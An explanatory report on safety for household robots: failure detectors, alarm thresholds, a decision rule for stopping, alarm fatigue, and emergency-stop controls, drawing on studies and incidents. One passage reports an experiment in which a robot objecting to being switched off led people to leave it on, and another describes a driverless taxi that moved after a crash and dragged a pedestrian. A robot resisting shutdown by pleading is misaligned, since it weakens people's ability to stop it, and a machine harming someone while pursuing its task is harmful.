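A policy's internal activations, the numbers it calculates as it turns images into movements, may contain signs of failure that its plans don't show. *SAFE* trained a small network to turn these numbers into a failure score. The network learned from runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark the moment when a run went wrong. Activations from failing runs often fell in the same region even when the tasks were different, which suggests that a detector could work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

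The physical test used a Franka robot arm and 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, for a total of 780. The researchers kept three tasks out of training to test the detector on new ones. On the real arm, one version of SAFE separated failures from successes better than any of the other detectors. In simulation, it gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 78 percent of the time on new tasks, compared with 74 percent for the best alternative. The score takes under a millisecond to calculate.

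That is useful but far from dependable, because more than a fifth of such pairs still come out in the wrong order. The alarm can also come too late. In one simulated run, the activations entered the failure region when the robot dropped a pot, and in a run on the real arm, the alarm came after an object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm at that moment can stop the robot from continuing without the pot, but it can't prevent boiling water from spilling.

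SAFE also needs examples of failure to learn from. A manufacturer can record a robot missing thirty grasps, but it can't let the robot scald people to collect training data. It would have to simulate dangerous failures or hope that they resemble harmless ones.

### Predicted and observed outcomes

A robot can predict what should happen next and check whether it does. After it lifts a 2 kg pot, for example, its motors should be carrying about 20 newtons more than before. If they aren't, the lift probably failed. This check can be very fast, but *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) notes that people have to describe every movement and task rule by hand for the system to recover.

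A neural network can learn to make the predictions instead. Seligmann and colleagues tested RAPT, a detector that predicts the robot's next joint or hand readings from its recent movements. RAPT was less accurate on average than their own method, but did better on one of the two policies in a drawer task. Predicting whole camera images would cover more of the room, but it is slow and noisy.

Before the robot moves, a model by Zhong and colleagues estimates the risk of a collision up to two seconds ahead for each possible movement. In 600 simulated runs, the task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher with the full system than with physical limits alone. The share of collisions the system failed to predict fell from 21 to 14 percent, which is still high for a robot near people.

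Predictions also fail when the robot has lost track of something. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot forgets where the obstacle is, it predicts a clear path and may not have time to stop when the obstacle reappears. A mismatch also won't appear if the robot does the wrong thing exactly as planned, such as pouring boiling water into a plastic cup that melts a minute later.

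### A second model as judge

A separate vision-language model can monitor the robot's camera feed and judge whether the task is going well. Unlike the faster detectors, it might recognise that the tablets on the table aren't rubbish. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines the two approaches, using a consistency detector to spot erratic movement and a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to explain failures as well as detect them, which should help a person decide whether to restart the robot.

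A large model used to judge the robot's policy is usually too slow to prevent a spill, since it may take several seconds to answer. It may also make the same mistakes as the policy, because both typically start from networks trained on huge collections of images and text. A judge from a different maker with its own camera would be more independent, though it would still have trouble in steam or darkness.

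### Where to set the alarm

Most of these detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from the scores of successful runs.

Suppose a robot has completed a task successfully 99 times. The maker records the detector's highest score from each run and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th lowest of these 99 scores. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent.

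The calculation works for any detector, however crude, and doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. But the 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the maker might have collected. For any one set, the true rate usually lies between about 2 and 10 percent, and it varies more with fewer runs. To reach 5 percent with only 20 runs, the maker has to set the threshold at the highest score, so a single odd run can push it high enough that the detector misses most failures.

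The method also doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch, because it uses only successful runs. A detector that produced random numbers could have a calibrated false-alarm rate and still be unable to distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

In a home, the weakest assumption is that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Suppose the calibration scores follow a bell curve and the maker collected them in a bright test kitchen. If evening light raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate increases from 5 to about 26 percent, although the robot may be working as well as before. A change that lowers the scores is more dangerous because the detector then misses more failures without anyone noticing.

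A maker could recalibrate the detector in each home, but at five successful runs a day, collecting 99 runs of one task would take almost three weeks. Someone would also have to confirm that each run succeeded, and an update to the policy could make them all obsolete. *SAFECAST* (2026) explores training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered scenes instead. That should help more with changes the maker anticipated, such as dim light, than with those it didn't.

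### How many failures the detectors catch

Seligmann and colleagues ran one of the fuller tests on physical robots. They gave two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, six tasks that included stacking, opening drawers and kitchen work, with about 80 runs of each task per policy. Their system raises an alarm if either the input looks unfamiliar or successive plans disagree. They set the thresholds from 20 successful runs, aiming for 5 percent false alarms. These are the results for five of the tasks:

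| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The same detector caught every failure in one case and a third of them in another. False alarms ranged from none to a third of successful runs. Using two detectors explains part of the excess over 5 percent, since two that each raise false alarms in 5 percent of runs can together do so in up to 10 percent. The small number of test runs explains some of the rest. On Stack T, X-VLA failed so often that the published accuracy figures imply only about one successful run to test for false alarms, so the 0 percent false alarm rate there is very weak evidence.

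The two signals complemented each other. Disagreement between plans worked best when the robot moved jerkily, while distance from the training data was better at catching endless retries. Both could miss a robot that confidently stopped or ignored its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues say that a robot near people can't rely on the system alone, and their results support this.

These tests define failure as not completing the task, so they don't directly measure household safety. A robot would pass if it put the pot on the counter but burned someone on the way, and it would fail if it gave up without harming anyone. A catch rate of 90 percent therefore doesn't mean that the robot would prevent 90 percent of injuries.

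### A fast alarm and a slower decision

Fast anomaly detectors give little guidance on how to respond, and models that can work out a response are slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system called AESOP that combines the two. A fast detector turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with those of ordinary scenes. If the scene looks unusual, a large language model decides whether it matters and which fallback to use. The fast detector was more accurate at spotting anomalies than GPT models that reasoned step by step.

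The robot needs to keep its alternatives within reach while it waits for the answer. In one test, a drone was trying to land on a red box and could instead land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. AESOP restricted its movements so that these alternatives would still be available when the slow model replied. Otherwise, the model might have chosen a landing place that the drone could no longer reach. A home robot has the same problem. If it carries a pot at half a metre per second and the model takes four seconds to answer, it moves two metres, and the clear counter it could have used may be well behind it.

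AESOP chose among fallbacks that people had written in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more flexible system, FORTRESS, which does its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal operation, a vision-language model looks for places that fit a general description, such as an empty flat roof for a drone. Another model lists about ten kinds of danger, such as high temperature or being near a person. The system stores these results. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS quickly checks which areas resemble the listed dangers and plans a route around them.

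On a real drone, the slow queries took about 4 to 16 seconds each. After an alarm, checking for danger took 0.011 seconds and planning the route took 1.28 seconds on average, so preparing in advance avoided most of the delay. A drone can hover while it plans, but a humanoid that kept walking would cover 1.8 metres during the planning alone.

The team also tested the danger check on scene descriptions from a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction, where a person standing on a ladder counted as dangerous but a ladder alone did not. The best version flagged 82 percent of the dangerous descriptions and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, a slower reasoning model from 2025, flagged all the dangerous descriptions but also 30 percent of the safe ones. Newer models may well do better.

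Results depended heavily on the choice of embedding model. One model recognised 97 percent of dangers in an artificial boating test but only 59 percent in the construction room. A maker therefore couldn't choose a model by testing it in one kitchen and assume that it would work in every home.

FORTRESS would suit a home robot that regularly looked for clear surfaces and stored their locations in case it had to put something down. But its danger zones are fixed, so they wouldn't follow a moving toddler. The robot would also have to recheck each stored surface before using it.

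*RoboDuo* (2026) applies the two-speed idea to ordinary failures. A fast policy attempts the whole task, and a slower system checks whether it succeeded. If the attempt failed, the robot tries again in small steps, such as grasping a bowl, and checks each one. This should help with a missed grasp, but trying again is a poor response if the first attempt hurt someone.

### From the alarm to safety

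Detection times in these studies often make a robot's reaction sound faster than it would be in a home, because timing stops at the alarm. The robot is safe only after it has chosen a response and carried it out.

The delay between a failure and the alarm is hard to measure because someone has to decide when the failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) examined each run frame by frame and marked the moment when the robot first clearly went off course, for example by missing its target or getting stuck. *SAFE* also marked failures by hand in simulation and found that its detector could sometimes raise the alarm before the marked moment. Because their robots could retry, Seligmann and colleagues did not mark failures and instead measured detection time as a share of the run. Their results show which detectors raise the alarm earlier, but not how many seconds of warning a household would get.

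Some of the delay is deliberate. To avoid alarms over one odd plan, Seligmann and colleagues smooth the disagreement score so that each new reading makes up only a tenth of it. Suppose the robot makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds, and the disagreement jumps from zero to twice the alarm threshold and stays there. The smoothed score crosses the threshold after seven plans, or 1.4 seconds. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the robot moves about 2 metres in that time. If it brakes at once and takes a second to stop, it travels another 70 centimetres. If it first spends 1.28 seconds planning a response while still moving at walking pace, the total distance rises from 2.7 to about 4.5 metres.

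The robot should therefore usually start slowing down at the alarm and make the detailed decision once it is standing still, provided that its body can stop safely from that position. The stoppability monitor of Sun and colleagues estimates whether it can. How strongly the robot should react to a doubtful alarm depends on how much trouble false stops cause the household.

Some failures, such as a pot slipping from the gripper, happen too fast for the robot to detect and respond to, so it has to prevent them. Others, such as putting a sock in the wrong drawer, can wait until a slow model or the owner detects them. For the cases in between, the most reliable remedy is to move more slowly near people. With the same 1.4-second detection delay and the same braking, a robot that has to stop within one metre can walk at no more than about 0.6 metres per second.

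## How readily should a robot stop?

An anomaly detector with a lower alarm threshold catches more real dangers but causes more false stops. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no setting is best on every measure, so the maker has to judge how many false stops to accept for each injury prevented.

### Stopping at the slightest doubt

A robot that stops needlessly while wiping a table delays the job by about a minute, but one that fails to stop when it should could crush a toddler's fingers and injure them permanently. The owner who bought the robot puts up with the needless stops, while the injured person may be a child or a visitor who had no say in the matter.

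Detectors are also immature, and the one that Seligmann and colleagues tested missed two thirds of the failures on one task. When so many failures go undetected, ignoring the alarms that do come seems reckless. A maker can start with a robot that stops readily and make it stop less often once thousands of hours in homes have shown which alarms are false, whereas starting with one that rarely stops may mean learning this from accidents.

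### When stopping does harm

Stopping a robot can itself be dangerous, for example if the robot freezes while helping a frail person out of a chair, blocks a doorway or falls as it stops.

People also disable machines that stop too often, so a more sensitive detector could lead to more injuries. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sensitive detector catches 90 percent of dangers, but half of all households turn it off because they find the frequent stops annoying. Across all households, it then catches 45 percent. A less sensitive detector that catches 70 percent, and that only one household in twenty turns off, catches 66.5 percent.

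### A rule for stopping

Whether a robot should stop depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the danger is real
- L is the harm from continuing if the danger is real
- l is the harm that remains after stopping if the danger is real
- c is the cost of a false stop

If the robot continues, the expected harm is pL. If it stops, the expected harm is pl + (1 − p)c, because a real danger may still do some harm and a false one costs c. Stopping is better when

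pL > pl + (1 − p)c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + L − l)

The difference L − l is the harm that stopping prevents. If it is zero or negative, no value of p justifies stopping. That would be the case for a robot that is holding up a person's full weight and can stop only by going limp.

To use the rule, someone has to put the harms on a common scale. Let one unit be the nuisance of a brief pause, and let a serious injury count as 1,000 units. These are illustrative values for two tasks:

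| Task and response | c | L | l | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table: pause | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Helping a frail person stand: freeze | 200 | 1,000 | 600 | 33% |
| Helping a frail person stand: lower them back onto the bed | 5 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.55% |

A robot wiping a table should pause even if the chance of danger is only about one in 1,000, but a robot helping someone stand should freeze only if the chance is above one in three. A false stop while the robot is helping someone up does 200 units of harm because it leaves the person half standing, with perhaps a one in five chance of a serious fall. Even when something really is wrong, freezing prevents less than half of the harm.

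In the last row of the table, the person and the danger are the same, but the robot has a better way to stop. This lowers the threshold for stopping from 33 percent to about half a percent. A robot with a gentle stopping routine can therefore stop much more readily, and improving the routine may do more for safety than improving the detector.

People will disagree about how many pauses they would accept to prevent one child's fingers from being crushed. If they would accept 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold for the table drops to about 0.01 percent.

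In practice, p has to be a real probability, but most detectors only produce a score. Zhong and colleagues trained their collision predictor with and without a penalty for over- or underconfidence. The penalty reduced the average difference between predicted risks and actual collision rates from 14 percentage points to 4, but hardly improved the predictor's ranking of movements from safest to riskiest. An error of 4 points is tolerable when the threshold is 33 percent, but far too large when it is 0.1 percent. For such low thresholds, it is safer to estimate p as the fraction of past alarms that were real.

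### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a robot works four hours a day, checks for danger once a second and raises a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks. It makes 14,400 checks a day, so it stops falsely about 1.4 times a day. If a real danger arises once in 1,000 working hours, or once every 250 days, the household gets about 360 false stops for each real one, even if the detector never misses a danger. One false alarm in 10,000 checks is a demanding target, since the fall predictor in SafeFall raised six in 10,000.

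When an alarm sounds, the chance that the danger is real is therefore about 1 in 361, or 0.28 percent. That is high enough to justify a pause at the table, where the threshold is 0.1 percent. The 360 false pauses cause 360 units of harm, and the one real pause prevents 990. But a 0.28 percent chance is far too low to justify a freeze while someone is standing up. An alarm would justify lowering them back onto the bed only if the detector raised fewer than half as many false alarms.

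An alarm is more likely to be real in tasks where danger is more common. If something went wrong once in every ten hours of helping people stand, the same detector would raise 3.6 false alarms for each real danger, so about 22 percent of its alarms would be real. That is well above the threshold for lowering the person, but not high enough for a freeze. A maker should therefore estimate p separately for each kind of task.

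Successive checks are not independent, although the calculation treats them as if they were. If steam covers the lens, the detector may raise ten false alarms in ten seconds, but the robot stops only once. If false alarms always came in groups of ten, the same detector would cause one false stop a week instead of ten.

This also limits how much it helps to stop only after two alarms in a row. If the checks were independent, the chance of two successive false alarms would be one in 100 million, and a household would see such a pair roughly every 19 years. If half of false alarms are followed by another, requiring two alarms only halves the number of false stops. It also delays a real stop by a second, in which a robot at walking pace covers 1.4 metres. Repeated checks aren't independent when the danger is real either, because a detector that mistakes a child's hand for a dishcloth will probably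 make the same mistake a second later.

### What a false stop costs a household

At about 1.4 a day, a household has about 525 false stops a year. If someone spends five minutes checking the robot and clearing each stop, that adds up to 44 hours. If the robot has two legs and one stop in 100 ends in a fall, false stops also cause about five falls a year. The same household faces a real danger only once or twice a year.

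The harm from stopping also depends on where the robot stops. A robot that stops in a doorway can trap someone who uses a walking frame and can't step over it. If it has fallen on a carpet with a friction coefficient of 0.5, dragging it aside takes about 150 newtons for a 30 kg robot, equivalent to lifting 15 kg, and 390 newtons for an 80 kg robot, equivalent to lifting 40 kg, which many older people can't do. A blocked doorway is most dangerous in a fire, when smoke may also make the robot's cameras unreliable and trigger the stop.

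For someone who depends on care, the worst harm from a stop may be a task left undone. If the robot stops at eight in the evening while bringing a woman her pills, and nobody visits until morning, she misses a dose. Her robot should warn a relative or carer as soon as it stops, but a robot that stops while dusting can wait to alert anyone. The value of c therefore changes through the day, and a maker that uses one average figure will get the most important cases wrong.

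### What people do about unwanted stops

No large study has yet followed households with capable robots, so the evidence comes from other machines. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a German survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, from 2020 to 2022. They estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, and permanently on 10 percent. A quarter knew of a resulting accident, and half said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate that defeated safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

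These estimates come from volunteers recruited at trade fairs and online, not from inspections. They also cover inconvenience in general, not only false stops. Workers defeated safeguards most often while finding and clearing faults, when a guard may keep them from watching the machine move. A parent trying to work out why a robot keeps stopping could well be tempted to do the same.

People seem more likely to defeat a safeguard the more it gets in their way. In the same survey, 45.4 percent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as a door that must be shut before the machine will run. Only 14.9 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which people generally find less of a hindrance. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) concludes that designers should reduce the incentive to defeat a safeguard. For a home robot, that means making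 stops fewer and shorter, as well as making the detector harder to switch off.

In hospitals, where people can't easily remove the alarms, nurses can be slow to respond to them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, researchers recorded 551 hours of care on video in a children's hospital. Of 11,745 alarms from bedside monitors, only 50, or one in 235, needed action. The nurses' median response time, after statistical adjustment, was 10.4 minutes. The ratio is close to the 360 false stops per real one in the example, but the monitors sounded about every three minutes, far more often than the robot would stop.

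False alarms don't necessarily explain a slow response, since a busy nurse may sensibly attend to something else first. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues noted in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015) that little empirical data supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals, though they cited psychology experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore them or respond more slowly. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 staff in São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses likewise said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response.

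Alarm fatigue can be fatal. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites 98 alarm-related injuries reported in the United States between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. A household whose robot has often stopped needlessly may likewise restart it without checking for a child.

Smoke alarms are the closest comparison in an ordinary home. In CPSC's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), 42 percent of American households with smoke alarms had heard one go off without a fire in the past year, mostly because of cooking. Only 3 percent had had an accidental fire. Yet only roughly 2 percent had disabled any alarms on purpose (27 percent of the about 8 percent who thought some of theirs weren't working), and only some of those households blamed false alarms.

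This suggests that people will tolerate an occasional false alarm from a device they consider necessary, but it is little evidence of whether they would tolerate 525 a year. The few disabled alarms also matter a great deal when a fire starts. In a 2015 fact sheet, the American fire-safety organisation NFPA reported that 46 percent of the smoke alarms that failed to operate in fires had missing or disconnected batteries. Nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnecting them.

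### The robotaxi that moved again

A maker may be tempted to have a halted machine move somewhere more convenient to avoid the problems it causes by staying put. This went badly wrong in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, after a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from the company Cruise. The taxi braked, but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her.

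In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her legs were in view of one of its cameras, but the software didn't recognise she was there. The taxi stopped again only because it detected that a wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

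Cruise had designed the taxi to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay where it was after others. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The updated software would have kept the taxi still. The company estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. Such a collision would be rare for any one car, but a large fleet can drive that many miles.

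Engineers call the taxi's goal a "minimal risk condition", which Koopman points out means only a stable, stopped state and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. The taxi had already stopped, and moving it to a better place reduced the risk to traffic but greatly increased the risk to the woman underneath.

Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have designed the car this way because its taxis had drawn intense public criticism for stopping and blocking traffic, including emergency vehicles. He doesn't show that this was the motive, but it is plausible, and makers of home robots will face similar complaints about robots stuck in doorways. Yet remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. If the taxi had waited briefly for their decision, it might have spared her the injuries from the dragging.

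A home robot that has just bumped into something it can't identify should keep its wheels or feet where they are until it knows where everyone is or a person has checked. Someone is far more likely to be under or against the machine after a collision than after an ordinary alarm, and waiting a minute usually does little harm. The robot can still draw its arm back a few centimetres to release a trapped hand, which the collision experiments support. But driving away with a child's sleeve caught in a wheel would repeat Cruise's mistake.

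### A ladder of responses

Besides continuing or stopping, a robot can slow down, pause, back away or ask someone. These milder responses let it react to weak evidence of a problem without disrupting the household. A fallback ladder orders the responses to a fault from slowing down to full lockdown.

The stopping rule extends to a ladder. If a stronger response adds Δc to the cost of a false alarm and removes a further Δl of the harm from a real danger, the robot should switch to it when

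p > Δc / (Δc + Δl)

For the robot wiping a table, with the same 1,000 units of harm if it continues, plausible values might be:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm left if the danger is real | Use it when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.1 | 400 | 0.02% |
| Pause, then resume if the way is clear | 1 | 10 | 0.23% |
| Stop until someone clears it | 20 | 2 | 70% |
| Lock down | 200 | 1 | 99.4% |

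An alarm that is right 0.28 percent of the time barely justifies a pause, and it doesn't justify a stop that a person has to come and clear. Most of the 525 false stops a year could therefore be pauses of a few seconds, which few people would bother to disable.

Slowing down has little downside and several benefits. If a robot slows from 1.4 to 0.4 metres per second, its kinetic energy falls by a factor of 12, and its stopping distance at a braking rate of 1.4 m/s² falls from 70 centimetres to 6. The robot also gains time to look again.

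During a pause, the robot can back away or ask for help. Backing away works well when the robot has come too close to someone but hasn't touched them, provided it can see what is behind it. Asking works well when a person can settle the question at a glance, such as whether the tablets on the table are rubbish. But questions interrupt people, and too many will teach them to say yes without looking. The robot also needs a safe fallback if nobody answers, perhaps because the only person at home is asleep.

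Zhong and colleagues built a sequence of fallbacks for when every movement the robot is considering would break a physical limit. The robot first makes a safe stop. If it is still stuck, it reverses briefly to the last position from which it had a permitted movement. It then looks for a new plan among a larger set of movements, and if that fails, asks a person to take over remotely. To keep the safe stop available, the system rejects any movement that would end in a state from which the robot couldn't brake safely. This is hard to guarantee for a legged robot, and any robot needs to check again for people behind it before reversing.

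Their simulation shows why the number of collisions alone is a poor measure of safety. They ran 600 attempts at household-style tasks with each version of the system:

| Version | Tasks completed | Collisions | Got stuck | Used the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety checks | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full physical limits | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
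| Full limits, random choice of movement | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Full limits, learned choice of movement | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The physical limits cut collisions from 18 to 4 percent of attempts, but the robot got stuck more often, in 17 percent of attempts instead of 12. When a learned model also chose among the permitted movements, the robot got stuck in only 9 percent of attempts and collided no more often. A robot that is better at finding alternatives can therefore collide less and stop less. But the simulation had no people in it, and getting stuck while putting away a bowl is much less serious than getting stuck while supporting someone's weight.

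Zhong and colleagues conclude that developers must report how often a robot uses each step of the ladder alongside its collision rate. Otherwise, a robot that hardly moves would look safest. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, similarly want reports on defences against attacks on robots to include false stops, interventions and successful recoveries as well as the dangers caught. For a home robot, the most useful figures would be false stops per 100 hours, how long each one lasted, and how often a person had to come. Buyers would also need assurance that the figures were complete. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, found that two of Cruise's reports on the San Francisco crash had left out that the car dragged a pedestrian.

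### When to lock down at once

For some faults, the milder responses are no use because the fault has disabled them or will still be there after a pause. The robot should then get to a safe state as directly as it can and lock down. A reasonable list for a home robot would be:

- **A fault in the stopping system.** If one of the two power switches has stuck or the safety controller fails its own test, the robot may not be able to stop next time.
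- **Movement against orders.** If an arm keeps moving after a command to stand still, slowing down or replanning relies on the commands that have just failed.
- **A failed brake or joint sensor.** The robot can no longer trust its own position or hold a load safely.
- **An overheating or damaged battery.** Waiting may lead to a fire.
- **Strong evidence of tampering.** Someone else may be giving the orders, and may also be able to clear an ordinary stop.
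- **A hard collision with a person.** The robot should release any pressure and then stay put, because it may not know who is underneath it or how badly they are hurt.

Most of these faults show up in simple measurements, such as a temperature or a mismatch between two switches, so an alarm based on them is much more likely to be right than one from a neural network processing images of a kitchen. The robot should slow down or pause for an unfamiliar object, a dirty lens or a brief disagreement between plans, and stop fully only if the doubt persists.

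Even an immediate lockdown must account for what the robot is doing. If a power switch sticks while the robot is lowering someone onto a bed, the robot should finish lowering them before locking down. If its battery overheats while it is blocking the only exit, and it can still move reliably, taking a few seconds to clear the doorway may be worth the risk.

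## Who in the house can stop the robot, and may it ever refuse?

A robot's own detectors miss many failures, so the people around it also need a way to stop it. In a home, the nearest person may be a child, a visitor or someone who can't get out of bed.

### What a button can't do

Suppose a robot's hand is moving at 1 metre per second towards a toddler, and a parent needs two seconds to notice, reach the button and press it. The hand travels two metres in that time and another 12 centimetres while the brakes take effect, so the parent is too late unless the toddler is more than 2.12 metres away. Even with a thumb already on the button, the parent needs about a quarter of a second to react, and the hand moves 25 centimetres before the brakes get the signal. A kick is faster still and is over before anyone can press the button. Mint mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance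 in China.

An emergency stop therefore can't replace automatic protection. It is useful for failures that last several seconds, such as when a robot keeps forcing a stuck drawer or sets off for the stairs with a full pot, and for mistakes that only a person would recognise, such as clearing away someone's pills.

### Five ways to stop a robot

The times in this table are rough estimates for a healthy adult in the same room:

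| Way to stop | Likely time | Where it works | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot's body | 2 seconds from a step or two away | Within arm's reach | A switch and its wiring |
| Wireless button, worn or carried | 1 second | Most of the home | A radio link and two batteries |
| Voice | 1 to 2 seconds | Within earshot | Microphones and speech recognition |
| Gesture | 1 to 2 seconds | In view of a camera | The camera and a neural network |
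| App | 10 seconds or more | Anywhere with a connection | A phone, a network and often the maker's servers |

The button on the body depends on the fewest parts, but the person has to walk up to a robot that may be flailing. NEO's hands can move at up to 8 metres per second, so nobody should have to reach past them. A button on the robot's back is also useless if the robot has fallen onto its back. Two buttons, one on each side, would be better.

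A wireless button works from a distance, but it can get lost down the side of a sofa, and its battery can run out. Rainbow Robotics supplies its two-armed RB-Y1 with both a wired button and a remote one. The company's *E‑Stop Basics* tells users to keep the stop within reach during all first tests and to check that it works before they steer the robot remotely or let it navigate. Few households would repeat that check without a reminder, so a home robot could prompt its owner to test the button once a month, as people do with smoke alarms.

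For a person who is pinned or lying in bed, voice may be the only way to stop the robot. Speech recognition usually runs on a powerful computer, and if that computer freezes, shouting does nothing. A small recogniser on the safety controller that detects a single word would avoid this problem. Suppose it misses one shout in twenty, and the stop button is out of reach one time in five. If these failures are independent, both will happen one time in a hundred, leaving the person with no way to stop the robot. The word "stop" on television may also trigger the recogniser, but a needless pause does little harm.

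Gestures are the weakest option because they rely on a camera and a network that interprets the images, either of which may have failed. Raising a palm at an approaching robot is still natural, so it makes sense as an extra signal to slow down.

The app is too slow for an emergency. If using it takes ten seconds, a robot's hand moving at 1 metre per second could travel ten metres before it stops. The app is more useful for stopping a robot that has gone into the wrong room, or for letting a relative in another town stop the robot if they see something worrying.

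People need to know what each stop control does. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop & Recovery* describes an on-screen emergency button for the four-legged RBQ that puts the joints into damping mode, as the button on the robot's back does. The company's other instructions describe an on-screen emergency button that cuts power to every motor. A trained operator can find out which applies, but a babysitter is likely to press any red button without checking what it does.

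### How untrained people use stop controls

Most experiments on stopping robots involve young, healthy adults who know that the robot is about to move. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a 30 kg humanoid walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second. Two thirds of them had never interacted with a robot. Each participant was told to stop the robot with a mouse button when it came as close as they found comfortable.

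The researchers estimated how close the robot could come before 20 percent of people would stop it. The distance ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres, depending mainly on the position of the robot's arms. People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when its arms were stretched fully forward than when its arms were down.

This suggests that novices can use a simple button and respond sensibly to a robot's reach. But each participant had a practice run and kept a finger near the button. If someone waited until the robot was 88 centimetres away and then took two seconds to reach for a button, the robot would travel 80 centimetres before it began to brake. The experiment measured comfort, and a person who is frightened or holding a baby may react differently.

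Even a person whose only task is to stop the robot may hesitate. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved with robot arms while a second person stood by with a red button. In one clip, the button operator starts to track the end of a descending robot arm with her eyes at 12 seconds. At 20 seconds the dancer pulls both arms in, perhaps for protection. The operator presses the button at 29 seconds, when the robot comes close to the dancer's thigh. The operator later said she had been unsure whether she pressed it properly and had worried about spoiling the dancer's session.

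Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The button can click, and the robot can light up and beep as soon as it receives the signal. If a stop is gentle and easy to clear, people will worry less about pressing the button unnecessarily. Practice should help too, and a maker could have everyone in the household stop the robot a few times on the day it arrives.

A robot's behavior can make people more hesitant to switch it off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave 85 people, nearly all of them students, the choice of switching off a robot after ten minutes together. When the robot objected, as it did for some participants, more people left it on. They hesitated longest when a previously businesslike robot made an emotional plea. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, people took three times as long to switch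 off a robot that had made agreeable or intelligent suggestions in a game.

Nobody was in danger in these experiments, so they don't show that people would hesitate in an emergency. Still, each second of delay lets a robot hand moving at 1 metre per second travel another metre, so a home robot should not plead, joke or argue when someone goes to stop it.

There seems to be little research on how older or disabled people stop robots. The closest evidence comes from *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), which tested an arm that people direct with their gaze. Such an arm could help someone who can't use their hands, but the emergency stop in the study was some distance from the user, which raised concern about future users' safety. Two participants were also unsure whether looking away would stop the robot.

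A person who can't press a standard button may need a switch they can operate with their head, breath or foot. That switch should connect directly to the safety controller. If it goes through the same software that lets the person control a robot arm with their gaze, one crash can leave them unable to control or stop the arm.

### Two robots that people struggled to stop

In early 2026, a humanoid robot dancing for diners at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, began pounding a table and sent plates and chopsticks flying. Three employees held on to it while one repeatedly tried to shut it off through an app, according to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026). The robot continued for about another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*.

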